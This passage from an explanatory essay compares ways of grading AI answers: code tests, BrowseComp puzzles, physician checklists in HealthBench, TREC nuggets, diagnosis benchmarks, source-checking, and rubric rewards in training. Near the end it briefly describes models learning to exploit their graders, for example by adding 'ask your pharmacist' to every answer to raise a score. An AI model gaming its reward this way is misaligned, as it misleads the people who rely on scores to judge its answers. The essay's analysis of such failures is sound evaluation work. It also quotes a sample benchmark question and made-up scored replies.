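Chatbots and web search are easier to compare fairly when the measure is whether people end up with working code. Participants turn whatever they find into a program, so graders don't have to extract an answer from a results page and can run the same tests on both groups' programs.

As in the health experiments, the result depends partly on the person. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, more experienced programmers were more likely to finish the harder task, whichever tool they had.

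A program's security is harder to grade than whether it runs, but it can be easier to grade than medical advice. Two reviewers checked the Java programs by hand for known mistakes, and their agreement was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The physicians who graded answers about gynaecological cancers barely agreed. The Java reviewers had a list of mistakes to look for, which made it easier to agree but could also have led them both to miss the same flaw if it wasn't on the list.

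For explanations and advice, the comparison is hardly more clear-cut than for health or news. When two researchers on Kabir and colleagues' team first labelled the same 20 ChatGPT answers, their agreement was only 0.45. They had to revise their definitions repeatedly before agreement reached 0.83.

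## Can factual questions be made as checkable as code?

Programs are easier to check than facts partly because someone can write the tests in advance. Researchers have tried to prepare factual questions in a similar way by writing questions to fit a known answer, listing what a good answer should contain, using cases with a known outcome, or comparing each claim with a source.

### Questions built backwards from an answer

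BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions that take a lot of searching but have short answers. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote them. The writer picked a person, place or thing, listed several facts that together should fit nothing else, and asked what they described. For example, one writer asked for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent more than 30 years in law enforcement.

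Suppose there were 300 such series with five main actors each. Someone starting from the question might have to look up 1,500 actors, but someone who already had the title would need to look up only five. A grader does even less, because it only compares the title with the reference answer.

Looking up those five actors shows that the series fits the clues, but the writer would have to rule out the other 299 series to be sure it is the only one. If two series fit, the grader will mark one of the right answers wrong.

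The writers kept only questions that another person couldn't answer within ten minutes and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't answer either. In OpenAI's first tests, most systems got less than 10% right. The best got about 50% but used far more computing power. Allabadi and colleagues tried 60 of the questions on an open-source research program and on products from Anthropic and Google, and all three scored zero. After they improved the open-source program, it got 10% right. These scores are from 2025, and newer models very probably do much better.

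The original program wrote one search query, opened the top page and answered from it. That would be enough for many everyday questions, but it failed on these. The improved version split each question into smaller ones, searched for each, and added new questions as it found more information.

BrowseComp mainly tests whether a system can keep searching until it finds a well-hidden fact. That skill helps with some real research, but most people don't ask puzzles with one short answer. Fewer than a fifth of the questions in Search Arena were simple and factual. A system that does well on BrowseComp could still misread a vague question or leave out an important warning.

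### Checklists written by experts

Graders can score longer answers with a checklist. For HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries helped write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A grader checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points.

Take the earlier question from someone on warfarin who wants to know whether ibuprofen would help a sore knee. These are three made-up replies:

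- **Reply 1:** "Ibuprofen reduces pain and swelling, and pharmacies sell it without a prescription."
- **Reply 2:** "Ibuprofen reduces pain and swelling, but taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist first."
- **Reply 3:** "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin, because it can cause serious bleeding. Rest the knee and try a wrapped ice pack."

A physician might write a checklist like this:

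| The reply should | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious bleeding | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Advise asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mention paracetamol as an alternative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List signs of bleeding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain what ibuprofen does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

Every claim in reply 1 is true, but it gets only 10% because it leaves out the danger. Reply 3 gives the warning and suggests ice, which is safe for the knee, but it gets only 50% because the physician didn't think of ice and the checklist gives no credit for it. If reply 2 added something false, it would lose no points unless one of the checklist items covered that mistake.

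The weights matter as much as the items. If the bleeding warning were worth 2 points instead of 5, a reply that omitted only that warning would still get 5 points out of 7. Cognition's coding benchmark avoids this by giving zero to any change that fails a "blocking" criterion, and a medical checklist could do the same.

An average score can also hide dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their performance fell by a third in the worst cases. Models were also unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. They need to ask because patients often leave out important symptoms, as they did in the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

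### Nuggets

TREC, the series of search evaluations, has used a simpler kind of checklist since 2003. Each item, called a nugget, is a fact that an answer either contains or doesn't. An assessor reads relevant documents, lists the nuggets, and marks each one "vital" if a good answer must include it or "okay" if it is worth having.

In 2024 TREC applied the method to systems that retrieve web pages and write an answer from them. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the results. The 301 questions came from Bing's search logs, and the organisers chose ones that called for long and possibly subjective answers. The main score is

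score = vital nuggets fully present in the answer ÷ all vital nuggets

Writing a list by hand took assessors about two and a half hours per question. When GPT-4o drafted the list and an assessor edited it, the work took about an hour. Pradeep and colleagues also tried having language models do everything, including deciding which documents were relevant.

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, in which European merchants shipped enslaved Africans to the Americas. The paper prints five items from the automatic list and five from a list that an assessor had edited, and marks the same answer against both:

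| Automatic list | In the answer? | Edited list | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured and sold slaves to Europeans (vital) | Yes | Sold slaves to European traders (vital) | Yes |
| Waged wars to capture more slaves (vital) | No | Sold war captives (okay) | No |
| Exchanged slaves for firearms (vital) | Partly | Sold criminals (okay) | No |
| Were crucial to the scale of the trade (vital) | Yes | Sold debtors (okay) | No |
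| Increased slavery within Africa (okay) | Partly | Did lasting harm to Africa (okay) | No |

On these items alone, the answer has two of the four vital nuggets on the automatic list (50%) and the only vital one on the edited list (100%). The full lists are longer, averaging about 18 and 14 items, so the overall scores may differ less. But the example shows how much the score depends on which facts someone calls vital.

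Such differences largely cancel out over many questions. Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 entries from research teams, once with the fully automatic method and once with edited lists and human marking. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.887, which means about 6% of pairs of entries swapped order. For single questions, the correlation averaged only 0.490, so about a quarter of pairs swapped. That average rose to 0.662 when both methods used the edited lists and differed only in whether a person or a model did the marking.

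Nugget scores are therefore good enough to compare systems over dozens of questions, but they are a poor guide to whether one answer is good. A test suite is a much more reliable way to judge a single attempt at a program.

### Cases with a known outcome

Sometimes events supply the reference answer. A patient falls ill, doctors run tests, and eventually they find the cause. Microsoft used such cases in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. An earlier version, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains how they turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test:

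1. The doctor or AI system gets two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It can ask questions or order tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it.
3. When ready, the doctor or system commits to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model compares this with the published diagnosis and gives a mark from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it gets at least 4, meaning that the patient's care would hardly change.

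Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one ranks the likely diseases, while another looks for evidence against the most likely one. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the system got 83% of the complex cases right. Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

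Knowing the correct diagnosis makes grading much easier. Nori and colleagues had Microsoft's physicians grade 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from people, and the physicians disagreed with the automatic grader on only five. In four of those five, they thought the grader had been too strict. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for people's. The physicians who graded answers about gynaecological cancers reached only about 0.1. They had to decide how accurate an answer was, whereas Microsoft's physicians only had to decide whether two diagnoses meant the same thing.

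A known diagnosis also prevents a persuasive but wrong explanation from earning marks. But it can't show whether the patient needed every test, so the researchers estimated their cost separately.

The simulation has no patient who might forget a symptom or misunderstand a question, and the Gatekeeper answers in clinical language. When someone orders a test that isn't in the case file, it makes up a plausible result. Nori and colleagues designed it this way because replying "not available" had hinted that the doctor or system was on the wrong track. The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its made-up results could also give hints. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and found possible problems in eight, but none that gave the diagnosis away.

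Existing tests of medical AI mostly use multiple-choice questions. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's test is much closer to real practice than multiple-choice questions are, but its facts still come from neat case reports.

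The cases came from a medical journal, which prints unusual ones that somebody solved, so the test can't include patients whose illness nobody ever explained. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would call in specialists for cases like these. Some models may also have been trained on the cases. The researchers kept the 56 newest ones separate to account for this, but a more recent model could have been trained on those as well.

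Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model cases that included real patients from the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, and it matched or beat the doctors. Using real patients avoids choosing cases because they make good puzzles, but the hospital had already treated them, so the study couldn't show whether the model's advice would have helped.

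Microsoft plans to test its system on patients at the same hospital, and EconoTimes reports that the researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Using real patients again will also bring back the problem of doctors disagreeing, at least until the patients' illnesses become clear.

Treatment is harder to check than diagnosis because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. Randomised trials can show whether a drug helps on average, but not whether it was the right choice for that patient.

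### Checking claims against a source

Methods such as FActScore split an answer into individual claims and compare each one with a source. This is easier than finding out whether the claim is true, and it is fairly repeatable because two people can look at the same text. But a false source can support a false answer, as the blog post about hot dogs did.

This method works best when the source itself determines the answer. If a tenant wants to know whether her lease allows dogs, and the lease bans all pets, an answer that matches the lease is also correct. The same is true of questions about the contents of a law or a company's returns policy, as long as the wording is clear. The method works much less well for history or medicine, where a source is one piece of evidence among many.

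Comparing claims with a source can catch false statements that a checklist doesn't cover, while a checklist can catch omissions. Using both would catch more errors than either alone, though someone would still have to judge which source and checklist items to use.

### Using checklists to train models

Developers train models on maths and code by rewarding right answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this depends on knowing the right answer. Checklists, often called rubrics, let developers reward answers to open questions too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the usual right-or-wrong check as a checklist with a single item. With several weighted items, an answer can receive part of the reward.

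Suppose a model makes four attempts at the warfarin question. One matches reply 1, one matches reply 3, and two match reply 2. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The formula that DeepSeek used for R1 gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the bleeding | 0.1 | −1.57 |
| Warns and suggests ice | 0.5 | −0.17 |
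| Warns and suggests a pharmacist | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Warns and suggests a pharmacist | 0.8 | 0.87 |

Training would strongly discourage the dangerous reply, as it should, but it would also slightly discourage the reply about ice, because the physician left ice off the list. An omission that lowered one answer's score by a few points in a test would now affect the answers the model gives every user. The model might also learn to add "ask your pharmacist" to every answer if doing so reliably raised its score by 2 points.

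Writing a checklist for each of thousands of training questions is expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes one called QuRL that takes the criteria for each question from web pages. This is much cheaper than hiring physicians to write the criteria, but errors on those pages can end up in them.

Checklists can also improve training on questions with a known answer. The survey describes criteria that deduct marks for faulty steps in a mathematical argument, even if the final answer is right. It also cites a 2026 finding that combining right-or-wrong rewards for closed problems with checklists for open ones worked better than using either alone.

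That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer the trained model's answers. Training on a checklist should raise the score on that checklist even if the answers get no better in other ways. Using a different language model as the final grader is a weak safeguard, because language models often make the same mistakes. In a more convincing test, physicians who had never seen the checklist would compare answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

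A model can also learn to exploit whatever grades it, which is why DeepSeek used a reward model only briefly. A detailed checklist is probably harder to exploit than a single overall rating because each item is specific, but an answer gets no credit for a good idea that isn't on the list.

### Questions that resist all four methods

The question about African rulers shows why contested history is hard to check. It has no short answer to build a puzzle around. Historians can agree that many rulers sold captives to Europeans and still disagree about how much responsibility those rulers bear compared with the European merchants who created the demand. No later event will settle this disagreement, and a reader can find respectable books on several sides.

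Whoever writes a checklist has to decide what matters. None of the nuggets that Pradeep and colleagues print for this question mentions rulers who objected to the trade, such as Afonso I of Kongo, who complained about it to the king of Portugal in 1526. This is partly because the question is only about how rulers contributed. But historians might disagree about whether the objections are vital to a fair answer or a digression.

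Advice that depends on a person's values raises a different problem. Suppose the knee gets worse, a surgeon offers to replace it, and the patient on warfarin asks a chatbot whether to accept. A grader can check what the chatbot tells her about the risk of bleeding or the usual recovery time. But whether months of recovery are worthwhile depends on how much the pain bothers her and what she hopes to do afterwards. Two patients with identical knees could reasonably choose differently, so no reference answer would suit both. Even if she has the operation, she will never know how she would have felt without it.

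A checklist can still require the chatbot to tell her the risks and ask what she wants from the operation. HealthBench tests that kind of skill, and models were unreliable at it.
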